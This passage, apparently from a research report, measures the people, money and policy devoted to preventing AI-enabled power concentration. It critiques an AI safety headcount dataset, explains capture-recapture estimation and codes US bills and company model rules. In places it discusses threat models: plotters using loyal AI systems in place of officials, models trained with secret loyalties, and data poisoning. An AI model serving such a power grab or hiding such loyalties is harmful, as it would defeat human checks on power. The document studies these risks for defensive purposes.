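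The AI Now Institute proposes campaigns on issues that affect people's daily lives, including data centres that raise energy costs and software that sets prices and wages for each person. Like most competition work, these campaigns generally belong in the wider category.

Two of AI Now's proposals come much closer to the strict definition. One is to organise workers to protect public institutions from "AI-enabled capture". The other is to resist DOGE, whose teams said that AI could automate government tasks and help decide which civil servants were essential. AI Now believes the real aim was to dismantle services and centralise power. Replacing officials who might object is the first mechanism on Longview's list, so a grant for either proposal could count as dual-purpose. A count that excluded all of AI Now's work because of its general outlook would leave out such grants.

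The remaining disagreement is partly about AI's capabilities. AI Now argues that AI concentrates power whether or not it works well, and that its benefits are overstated. People who worry about coups expect AI to become good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials. If they are right, protections that rely on AI's failures, such as exposing how badly an automated system performs, will become less useful as AI improves.

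### Would existing institutions stop a takeover?

The case for counting wider work is that a takeover would probably happen in stages. Early on, a would-be ruler might need a secret contract, a merger or a change in the law, and a reporter, a competition authority or a court could still stop him. These institutions need money and trained staff long before a takeover attempt. Longview Philanthropy, despite its strict criteria, says that a society that handles unemployment and other economic upheaval well will be better placed to resist extreme concentration. By that reasoning, even ordinary work on labour policy helps a little.

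The case against is that these institutions rely on people to carry out their decisions. A court's ruling that an order is illegal has force because soldiers and officials then refuse to obey the order. A EuroSafeAI member's post on power concentration applies this to research on coups. Democracies mostly prevent coups through legitimacy, professional norms and the many people who can block a decision, all of which assume that a plotter needs wide cooperation.

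Speed could be a problem too. Rose Hadshar, quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks on power that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. For example, someone using a large AI workforce to seize power might finish before a court had scheduled a hearing.

Both arguments are plausible, and they apply to different stages. Wider work deserves more credit for blocking the early steps than for stopping someone who already controls an automated army. It deserves the most credit when it keeps people in positions where they can refuse to cooperate. By that standard, a union contract that required a human to approve every eviction would deserve more credit than a campaign for cheaper cloud computing.

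### Evidence that would settle the credit

A small change in the share of wider work that is credited can outweigh everything else in the count. Crediting just 1% of Humanity AI's pledge would add $5 million, more than the $4 million maximum that the Future of Life Institute announced for its whole programme. Nobody can currently justify choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%, so wider work should get no partial credit in the narrower totals until there is better evidence.

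Grantees' output is the easiest evidence to collect. Two coders could apply the coding sheet to a random sample of reports, lawsuits and campaigns from organisations such as AI Now. If 4 of 80 items (invented figures) would obstruct one of Longview's three mechanisms, about 5% of the money could move into the dual-purpose total. This would show how much of the work is relevant, but not whether it succeeds.

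Researchers could study how existing checks succeed by recording what stopped failed coups and executive power grabs. If court rulings and exposés mostly worked because people then refused orders, their value should fall as AI replaces those people. If they mostly worked by cutting off money or equipment, or by alerting foreign governments, more of that value might survive.

Exercises could test the same question for future AI. Former officials, judges and journalists would play through a power grab in which the plotter has loyal AI systems in place of staff. Some groups would have a strong press and an active competition authority, and others would not. If the plotter did equally well against both, researchers would have a reason to give the wider work little credit. The players would have to guess what the AI systems could do, so the organisers should repeat the exercise with weaker and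 stronger systems. Evidence from real agencies would be better. As governments automate departments, researchers can check whether inspectors and reporters still learn about illegal orders when fewer employees are there to report them.

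## Counting people and organisations

Working out how much wider work should count would take new research. Counting the people who do dedicated work should be easier, because researchers can write to them and ask. The only figures so far are two informed guesses. 80,000 Hours puts the number at a few dozen people, and the EuroSafeAI member puts it at perhaps a dozen full-time workers.

Different counts of the same field can all be right. Suppose that 12 people work on AI power concentration full time and another 24 give it a quarter of their time. The field then has 36 people, 12 of them full time, or 18 full-time equivalents (12 + 24 × 0.25). Anyone who quotes one of these numbers needs to give its unit.

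The guesses are difficult to trace to actual people. 80,000 Hours names six organisations, but its list also covers past work and organisations that are merely interested in the problem, so it doesn't show who is working on it now. 80,000 Hours says in its career guide that only tens of people focus directly on the problem, but the note for that claim cites a history of the world economy, apparently because of a numbering error. The EuroSafeAI member names three organisations (Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI itself) and mentions scattered work elsewhere.

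### A headcount of AI safety

The closest thing to a public list is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers AI safety as a whole. The version first posted in September 2025 listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs and 45 non-technical organisations, covering policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 FTEs. Of the technical FTEs, 620 were at organisations still active, which gives a total of 1,109 FTEs when added to the non-technical staff.

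McAleese found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and got more data from the head of a training programme. He visited each organisation's website, then estimated its FTEs by looking at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications and making what he calls "an intuitive guess". For large companies, he worked partly from their published research agendas.

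80,000 Hours relies on this dataset for its estimate that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control. The dataset doesn't support that estimate, because it also counts people who do other work. The non-technical list includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. McAleese told a reader that the technical list covers security, evaluations and work on misuse as well as misalignment.

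### What the critics said

The most important criticism came from a university researcher in technical safety, who objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do such work without using the label or belonging to a safety group. The critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at university programmes on "responsible AI", and asked for a written rule on what qualifies. McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations as a proxy. He said his method would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and that he might add an "other" category for such people.

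Broad institutes can also be overcounted. The table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the entry to about 6. He expected similar problems with other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to estimate the relevant fraction at each organisation, but accepted that he might have set some too high.

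The academic critic expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount. Another reader tried to measure the undercount, using the fact that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. If each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, the current figure is probably too low as well, and the true number is perhaps 50–100% higher. The technical total would then be about 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

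That correction is less certain than it looks, because McAleese had also changed his model. The old model assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The new one assumes that it has been its present size since the year it was founded, which inflates the early years even if he found nobody new. So the rise doesn't show how many people he had previously missed. The new assumption also makes his growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs unreliable, because it leaves out growth within existing organisations.

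### Checking the tables

The tables contain some plain errors. Apart Research, which runs research sprints, originally had two rows, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. A reader pointed this out, and McAleese replaced them with a single row of 30. The corrected technical table has 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations, but the totals printed underneath are still 70 and 645. His revised text gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, but the table still has 45 with 489, so readers can't check the four additions. The new overall total is 1,104, almost the same as before.

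Six organisations appear in both tables. This is reasonable for the UK AI Security Institute, which could have 50 people on technical work and another 25 on governance. It is harder to justify for Epoch AI, which has 5 FTEs for "AI forecasting" in one table and 20 for "forecasting" in the other, so those five people may be counted twice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of direction is recorded as a technical group closing in 2024 and an advocacy group being founded the same year, which doesn't affect the active total.

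McAleese counts AI companies less consistently. A reader asked why the non-technical table included Google DeepMind but not the governance staff of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. McAleese promised to add more companies, and the table now lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind, but none for Anthropic or xAI. On the technical side, he gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, half his figure for Apart Research. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating companies that had grown quickly.

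The category labels can hide work relevant to AI power concentration. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are listed under interpretability, so anyone searching by category would miss any Anthropic staff who audit models for secret loyalties.

### Ten people out of 1,109

Only one entry in either table has a label close to power concentration. Formation Research, with 2 FTEs, comes under "lock-in risk research". Adding all 8 of Forethought's FTEs gives

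10 / 1,109 ≈ 0.9%

This figure is too high for these two organisations and too low for the field. Its appeal is that it is simple and anyone can reproduce it.

Forethought works on much more than coups. In Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the organisation expected its research in 2026 to cover five topics:

- the character of AI systems, including how they should respond to requests that would help someone gain power
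- follow-up work on AI-enabled coups
- what would make the long-term future go well
- deals between people and AI systems
- the governance of space

It budgeted for 12.93 FTEs, or 16.02 if it could raise more money. Forethought's *About us* page listed 14 staff in late November 2026, nine of them with research titles.

Public information about individuals narrows the estimate only slightly. Forethought's *Donate* describes Stefan Torges, the head of strategic initiatives, as currently focused on mitigating coups. Tom Davidson's focus is less clear. His website lists two recent themes, coups and the speed of AI progress, which suggests he spends about half his time on coups. The publication list in Forethought's *Tom Davidson* suggests a smaller share. Of seven consecutive entries beginning with the 2025 report on coups, only that report and an article on whether one country could outgrow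 the rest of the world are clearly about power concentration. A third, on preventing data poisoning, could help against secret loyalties.

| Forethought staff, November 2026 | Evidence | Low FTE | High FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan Torges | Focused on coups, but in a role that could cover other research | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tom Davidson | One of two themes, and two of seven publications | 0.3 | 0.5 |
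| The other 12 | No published shares | 0 | 12 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 13.5 |

The true figure is surely well inside this range, since some of the other 12 must work on the subject and they can't all do so full time. Emailing Forethought would narrow the range more than further reading. The budget helps convert headcounts into spending. The basic plan costs $4.1 million, or about $317,000 per FTE including programme expenses. That is more than the $150,000 to $250,000 assumed earlier in the check on private funding, so a dozen full-time workers might cost closer to $3.8 million a year.

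Formation Research also has a wider subject than its place in the calculation suggests. It studies "lock-in", which its founder defines in *Here Are The Pathways* as a feature of the world, usually a bad one, becoming stable for centuries or longer. The routes to lock-in include coups and long-term power concentration, but also takeover by misaligned AI, war between great powers and the erosion of democracy by social media. The founder was also building a "model organism", an AI system deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it, for work on secret loyalties. That project counts as dedicated work, but a project on social-media algorithms would not.

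The 0.9% figure is too low because the tables leave out much of the field. 80,000 Hours and the EuroSafeAI member together name eight organisations. Three of these (the Future of Life Foundation, the Institute for Law & AI and EuroSafeAI) have no row in either table. The calculation also counts none of the 39 FTEs at another three (Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute).

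EuroSafeAI would be difficult to add to the count. EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety for Democracy* describes a non-profit led by the computer scientist Zhijing Jin, with a general programme on harmful uses of AI, misalignment and interactions among many AI systems, but gives no staff number. Its *Democracy Defense* covers the most relevant research line, but one of the papers there is about whether AI agents can share resources sustainably. Anyone counting would have to ask which people work on threats from rulers and how much of their time they spend on it.

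The share depends almost entirely on how the counter treats these mixed organisations:

| Who counts | FTEs | Share of 1,109 |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the ten FTEs at Forethought and Formation Research (an assumed split) | 4 | 0.4% |
| All ten | 10 | 0.9% |
| The same, with Forethought's 14 staff from November 2026 | 16 | 1.4% |
| All five named organisations that have a row | 49 | 4.4% |

Power concentration is a small part of the work at AI safety organisations on any of these counts, but the data can't show whether one person in 23 works on it or one in 277. The third row is a misleading sign of growth because it divides a 2026 figure by a 2025 total, and the rest of AI safety probably grew too in the 14 months between them.

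### People outside the staff lists

Fellows are easy to overlook because their positions are temporary. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has one group mentored by Forethought's staff. MATS's *Forethought* lists six topics, including power concentration, space governance and the speed of AI progress. Another group works with Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on what happens when states and companies no longer need people's labour. MATS's description of that group, *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, invites fellows to look for ways of redistributing wealth that would survive political turmoil and reduce the concentration of power. A fellow in either group might spend three months on power concentration or no time at all. McAleese's table already lists 20 FTEs at MATS, so anyone counting fellows separately would have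 to check whether those 20 include them.

Forethought also helps people it doesn't employ. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered contracts, seed funding, introductions to donors and help with setting up projects. Forethought was looking for expertise in areas such as national security, antitrust and the decline of democracies. The form had a deadline of 1 February 2026, but Forethought's *Careers* still listed an open-ended form that August. The people it supports might not appear on any organisation's website, or might appear on a university page that doesn't mention power concentration.

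Longview Philanthropy's career grants could add more people in late 2026. Staff at AI companies are even harder to find. Forethought says it works with leading companies on audits for secret loyalties, so some of their staff must be spending time on this, but they may not be identifiable by job title.

Some people working on AI power concentration are outside AI safety circles. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, the fund backed eight fellowship teams, with 14 members in total, in November 2024. The teams studied how Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate cloud computing and the distribution of AI models. The coding sheet classes this as wider work, but the 14 fellows outnumber the dozen people thought to work full time on extreme power concentration, and McAleese's tables don't include the fund. Including or excluding such groups can therefore change a headcount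 as much as including or excluding Forethought.

### Building a roster

A better count would start with people instead of organisations:

1. Choose a date, such as 1 December 2026, and apply the categories from the coding sheet.
2. Make a roster with one row per person. Draw names from the authors of relevant papers, grant recipients, staff pages and fellowship lists, and merge the rows of anyone who appears under two employers.
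3. Record each person's share of time on dedicated work and, separately, on dual-purpose work.
4. Email each person to confirm the shares.
5. Report the number of people, the number working full time and the total FTEs, and say how many of the entries the people themselves confirmed.

The email should be short enough to answer in two minutes. It could ask what share of the person's working time over the past three months went to understanding or preventing lasting control by a few people through AI, and what share went to other work that would make such control harder. Three months is better than one week, which might fall just before a deadline. The email could end by asking who else works on the problem.

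People who don't reply should stay on the roster, with their time entered as a wide range, such as 10% to 100% of full time, and marked as a guess. Leaving them out would count their time as zero. Some people will want their names kept private, especially if they work for a government or an AI company. Whoever does the count can publish only totals and let one outside checker see the names.

The roster needs a rule for temporary workers and another for support staff. An invented example shows both:

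| Person | Time on the topic | Months in the year | Dedicated FTE | Dual-purpose FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank researcher on coups | 100% | 12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Law professor | 20% | 12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fellow | 100% | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Company engineer who audits models for hidden objectives | 50% | 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Operations manager at a mixed organisation | 33% | 12 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.78 | 0.50 |

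The operations manager is counted at 33% because the organisation's researchers spend a third of their time on the topic. The fellow adds a quarter of an FTE to the annual total, but a headcount on a single day would include them as one full person or leave them out. A headcount in July, when many fellowships are running, could therefore make the field look larger than one in December.

### Estimating the people missed

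Even a careful list will be incomplete. If two people build lists separately, the overlap between the lists gives an idea of how many names both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that one list has 30 names, the other has 24, and 11 names appear on both (all invented). Together they contain 30 + 24 − 11 = 43 different people. The first list found 11 of the 24 people on the second, or 46%. If it found 46% of everyone, the field has about 65 people. The Chapman estimator adjusts this calculation slightly because it tends to run high in small samples:

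N = (30 + 1)(24 + 1) / (11 + 1) − 1 = 775 / 12 − 1 ≈ 64

So about 21 people are on neither list. The standard error is about 10, calculated as

√[(31 × 25 × 19 × 13) / (12² × 13)] ≈ 10

where 19 and 13 are the numbers of names found on only one list. The 95% range is roughly 44 to 83 people, which is wide, but more informative than 43 names with no indication of how many are missing.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, which is almost certainly false in a small field. People who attend the same workshops and cite one another will appear on both lists, and both will miss a professor of constitutional law who works alone. The extra overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low.

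The same 30, 24 and 11 names could easily come from a field of 100 people. In this invented case, 44 of them belong to a close circle and 56 do not:

| | Close circle | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| On list A | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| On list B | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Expected on both by chance | 10.9 | 0.4 | 11.3 |

The counters would see 11 shared names, estimate 64 people and miss more than a third of the field. The true total would lie outside their 95% range, because that range accounts for chance but not for friends being more likely to appear on both lists. Estimating the close circle and everyone else separately helps a little. With all 11 shared names in the close circle, the formula gives about 43 people there and 34 elsewhere, or 77 in total. But the 34 is barely more than a guess, because it comes from two tiny lists with no names in common.

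The method gives an unreliable estimate when applied to the two published lists of organisations. 80,000 Hours names six, the EuroSafeAI member names three, and only Forethought is on both lists. The formula gives (7 × 4) / 2 − 1 = 13 organisations, five more than the eight named. The lists aren't independent, because the EuroSafeAI member's post links to the 80,000 Hours profile. They also use different criteria, since one covers past work and general interest while the other covers groups doing most of the current work. This difference reduces the overlap and raises the estimate, which may partly offset or outweigh the effect of shared contacts.

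For a proper test, the counters should use the same date and definition but start from different places. One could begin with Forethought's collaborators and recipients of AI safety grants. The other could begin with scholars of coups, administrative lawyers and experts on military procurement, and ask them who is studying AI. Neither should see the other's list until both are finished. Names suggested in reply to the confirmation email should go into a third list, because people tend to suggest their friends. Whoever compares the lists should also check for inconsistent spellings, since each missed match would raise the estimate. In the example, finding 10 shared names instead of 11 would raise it from 64 to 69.

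Like the correction for recall, the formula can't adjust for work that a company keeps private. Whoever does the count would have to ask the companies how many of their staff work on the problem, and report any refusals alongside the total.

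## Counting policy campaigns and advocacy

Some of the people on such a roster try to change laws or company policies instead of doing research. Their work leaves records, but governments and companies keep those records for other reasons, so they often show that somebody lobbied on an AI bill but not whether the aim was to stop a few people from gaining control.

| Record | What a counter can add up | What it leaves out |
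|---|---|---|
| Bills | Provisions, sponsors and stages reached | Whether a provision is likely to become law |
| Lobbying reports | Dollars per client and quarter | Which side the lobbyist took, and how much went on each bill |
| Election spending | Dollars for or against a candidate | Why the donor cares about the race |
| Consultation responses | Submissions and the changes they ask for | How many people are behind them, since one group can organise thousands of identical letters |
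| Open letters | Demands and signatories | Whether signatories did anything except sign |
| AI companies' rules for their models | Commitments | Whether the models follow them |

In the United States, lobbyists report each quarter roughly how much a client paid them, or how much their employer spent, along with the subjects and often the bill numbers. They don't have to say which side they took or divide the total between bills. Suppose a hypothetical company reports $900,000 and lists six bills, one of which would ban secret loyalties in AI systems. An equal split would assign $150,000 to that bill, but the company might have made one phone call about it or spent most of the quarter trying to defeat it. Spending on the bill should therefore be recorded as a range from zero to $900,000, with the side marked as unknown unless a public statement settles it.

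Some lobbying produces no public text. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before *Politico* published it in October. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices after advocating the ideas for months, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Punchbowl News report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass AI safety legislation. Outsiders know the contents of the bill and the email only because journalists obtained them.

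Election records have a similar weakness, because a fund set up to influence AI policy can pay for advertisements about crime or taxes, and the filing will name only the candidate. The sums are likely to grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites Irwin's reporting that AI money in the 2028 election will far exceed what donors spent in the 2026 midterms. Longview's grants won't be part of that spending, because its call excluded partisan and election work.

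Bills are easier to count because their text is public. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) is a good starting point, and lists each bill's sponsors, main provisions and status. It gives the House and Senate versions of the AI Fraud Accountability Act a single row, but a search of Congress's own database would return two bills. The 2025 version of the tracker has only four categories, for consumers, developers, weather technology and workplaces. A bill about AI-enabled coups would probably come under developers, along with anything on national security or foreign states, so finding it would require reading the entries.

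### A test for provisions

The unit of counting should be the provision, because one bill can contain a dozen unrelated measures. For each provision, the coder asks whether the text limits who can control powerful AI or only sets how safe the AI must be. One test is to imagine a would-be ruler who owns an AI system and complies with the law. If he could meet the requirement and still take power, the provision is about safety. For example, a rule that no model may help anyone make a pathogen wouldn't hinder him, but a rule that nobody may change a model's instructions without a second person's approval might.

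Three codes cover most provisions:

- **Control:** the text limits who can direct powerful AI, what they can use it to do to other people's freedom or political rights, or how easily they can capture the institutions that check them.
- **Safety:** the text sets requirements that a would-be ruler could meet without giving anything up.
- **Two-way:** the text gives a person or public body new power over AI, which could either stop a power grab or help with one.

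A provision coded as control then goes through the coding sheet like any other item, to decide whether it is dedicated or dual-purpose.

### Three bills in December 2026

Three proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Trahan later revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The table applies the test to the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe in their comparison.

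| Provision | Bills | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government power to block dangerous models | All three | Two-way | Could stop a reckless company, or a company the government dislikes |
| Approval required before release | MONITOR | Two-way | Gives officials a say over every advanced model |
| Government evaluators inside companies, testing models before internal or external use | SAFE | Two-way | Could expose what insiders are keeping to themselves, but gives officials an early look |
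| Checks by independent verification organisations | FRONTIER, MONITOR | Safety | Would become control if verifiers had to look for secret loyalties |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE | Safety | Applies to speed, whoever directs the model |
| Liability for unintended actions against third parties | SAFE | Safety | A model that helps its owner seize power is doing what the owner intended |
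| Minimum levels of human oversight in AI development | SAFE | Control | Keeps employees who could notice a plot or refuse to help |
| Stronger state laws stay in force | All three | Control | A captured federal regulator couldn't remove every safeguard |

The result depends on the unit counted. Two of the eight provisions (25%) limit who can control AI, or 4 of 13 (31%) if each provision is counted once for every bill that contains it. All three bills contain at least one such provision, so a campaigner could truthfully say that every serious proposal before Congress limits who can control AI. A sceptic could truthfully reply that the comparison describes no provision whose stated purpose is to stop anyone from seizing power. That reply is more informative here, because the one control provision that all three bills share is mostly there to protect the states' right to regulate.

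The human-oversight provision is also weaker than the table suggests. The draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require human oversight, but wouldn't require it directly. Hashim and colleagues value the provision mainly as a way to stop companies from fully automating AI research, which is a concern about losing control of AI.

A bill's definitions can matter as much as its provisions. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, that draft based its definition of "catastrophic risk" on death, serious injury and property damage. A president who used AI to cancel an election without hurting anyone would cause none of these. Unlike comparable state laws, the draft did not require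 the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover damage that builds up over time. A coder should check which definition the current text uses, since adding a phrase about unlawful seizure of power would turn several safety provisions into control provisions.

Coders also need to record which version of a bill they coded. In a summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors promised uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. By December, the revised bill left stronger state laws in place. A count based on the July summary would miss one of the Act's three entries in the table, the only one of them coded as control.

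### Government power to block models

Proposals to give the government power over AI models were common in 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted similar powers in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies went further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

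The Sanders bill shows why coding whole bills doesn't work. A ban that applied to everyone, including the government, would clearly limit control, because nobody could have a superintelligent system. But the new department would answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, so the part of the bill that creates it needs a two-way code.

Like government oversight in general, a power to block models makes it harder for a company's executives to seize control and easier for officials to do so. An official could shut down the models that journalists and opposition parties use and leave a loyal company's models running. The likelihood of this depends on details that summaries often omit, so the coder should record who can use the power, what triggers it, who can overturn it and when it expires. For example, an order that lapses after 14 days unless a judge renews it is harder to abuse than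 an open-ended one.

The SAFE AI Act does fairly well on the first two questions. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. The timetable is more worrying because, as Hashim and colleagues note, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the two-way power would exist without most of the rules meant to accompany it.

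However, the comparison should be with current practice, not with a government that has no such power. Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If officials can already delay a model informally, a law with written criteria and a right of appeal might reduce their discretion. The same licensing provision could therefore count as control in December 2026 and as two-way in a country whose government had never interfered with a release.

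Opposition to blocking powers is just as ambiguous. Hashim criticises Anthropic's leaked draft because it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. That is a serious fault if the danger is a model escaping human control, but someone who mainly feared a president with power over every AI company might see some merit in it. A campaign for or against such a provision should keep its two-way code until its organisers say which danger they mean.

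### How often laws mention the risk

Reading provisions one at a time is slow, so researchers have used language models to code whole archives. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built the largest such collection from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies. Under the title *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, CSET describes a pilot covering more than 950 documents and reports an expansion to more than 1,000 in April 2026.

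Power centralization is one of the risks covered by the fewest documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The figures below come from the 684 American federal documents that Hung and colleagues analysed.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents that cover it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
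| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |

Misaligned AI gets less than twice as many mentions as power centralization but ten times as many detailed treatments. Only one document treats power centralization in detail, so the second ratio could change a lot if coders disagreed about two or three documents. Power centralization's gap with weapons and cyberattacks is too large for such disagreement to matter.

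Experts seem to think the risk deserves more attention than it gets. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that an expert panel gave five risks, including power centralization, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with better mitigation. Hung and colleagues suggest that disputes about values and about who should get what lead legislators to avoid risks like this one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative adds that some risks don't map directly onto established regulatory concepts. Privacy, by contrast, already has a body of law that a new bill can extend.

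The count of 21 documents could be too high or too low. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to score documents too highly when they contained governance language, which would inflate the count. But a document gets credit only if it discusses the risk itself, which could make the count too low. A law requiring a human to authorise every use of force would obstruct an AI-enabled coup, yet it would get no credit unless it mentioned concentrated power.

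Such laws might be among the 415 documents that mention national security, 282 of which describe governance measures for that sector in detail. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the 2026 defence authorisation act has provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Two coders could apply the control test to a random sample of 60 of the 282. If six passed, to take a made-up number, about 28 of the 282 would limit control, more than the 21 documents that mention the risk by name.

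The archive also leaves out laws that don't deal specifically with AI, such as constitutional limits on presidents and laws against coups, which apply whatever tools the plotters use. The table therefore measures how much attention the risk gets in AI policy, which is the relevant measure for counting advocacy, but not how well the law protects people. It also omits the three December bills, because the federal documents in the analysis end on 20 January 2026.

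### Company rules on seizing power

Campaigners also try to change texts other than laws. The post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments against 29 risks and found that they left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The average score was 0.64 out of 3. Companies' own rules gave the strongest coverage of the risks most relevant to advanced AI.

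Anthropic sets out rules for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 edition has a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. This rule applies to Anthropic as well as its customers. The reasoning, as in the research on coups, is that an AI that refuses to help can provide some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide when they disobey orders. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts or voters, and acts openly. The rule passes the control test and counts as dedicated because of its stated purpose.

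OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the editions from late 2025, OpenAI committed not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life. These commitments count as dual-purpose because they cover some of the steps a would-be ruler might take but are not specifically about seizing power.

A company can rewrite such a document at any time, so an entry needs the date of the edition. It should also list the models the rules cover. Anthropic said in January that its constitution was for its general-access models, and that some models trained for specialised purposes didn't fully fit it. A model built for an army or an intelligence agency might be the one a plotter would most want. Published rules also can't stop a chief executive from secretly ordering staff to train a model without those rules, so Forethought and others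 want outside audits as well.

### Campaigns over who controls AI

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most prominent recent case of advocacy over who controls military AI. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Both demands pass the control test because they limit how the military could use a powerful model against other people. But a private company that can veto military decisions has power that voters didn't give it, so a coder should add a two-way flag.

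The dispute is hard to count because much of it is ordinary business and law. Anthropic was negotiating a contract, and legal fees don't appear in lobbying reports. Its supporters also backed it for different reasons. A group that objects to the government punishing a company for its speech is defending a check on power, but it isn't necessarily campaigning about AI. Each supporter therefore needs a separate entry, coded from its own letter or court brief.

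Older campaigns can also qualify. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, has spent more than a decade campaigning for a treaty to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Most of its arguments concern civilians and the laws of war, but its main demand counts as dual-purpose under the rule for autonomous weapons.

Campaigns for AI safety legislation are easier to find, and their language can make them look like campaigns about power. In an open letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least 17 other organisations asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards for advanced AI. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and no override of state laws. The first demand is two-way, the second is about safety and the third limits control. The letter's stated concern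 is catastrophic risk from AI systems that escape human oversight, so the campaign as a whole is not dedicated to power concentration.

The letter also counts as one campaign, however many groups signed it. The Future of Life Institute signed it and has funded work on power concentration, so someone who classified campaigns by their signatories instead of their texts might count the letter. Common Cause and Issue One, which work on democracy, also signed. Their signatures show that democracy groups now take an interest in AI legislation, but the letter itself is not about coups.

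Slogans also need careful coding because they can be ambiguous. Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". That could mean control by people instead of AI systems, or control by the public instead of a few companies. To tell which, a coder has to look at the standards Altman and Brockman propose.

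### Comparing campaigns and their spending

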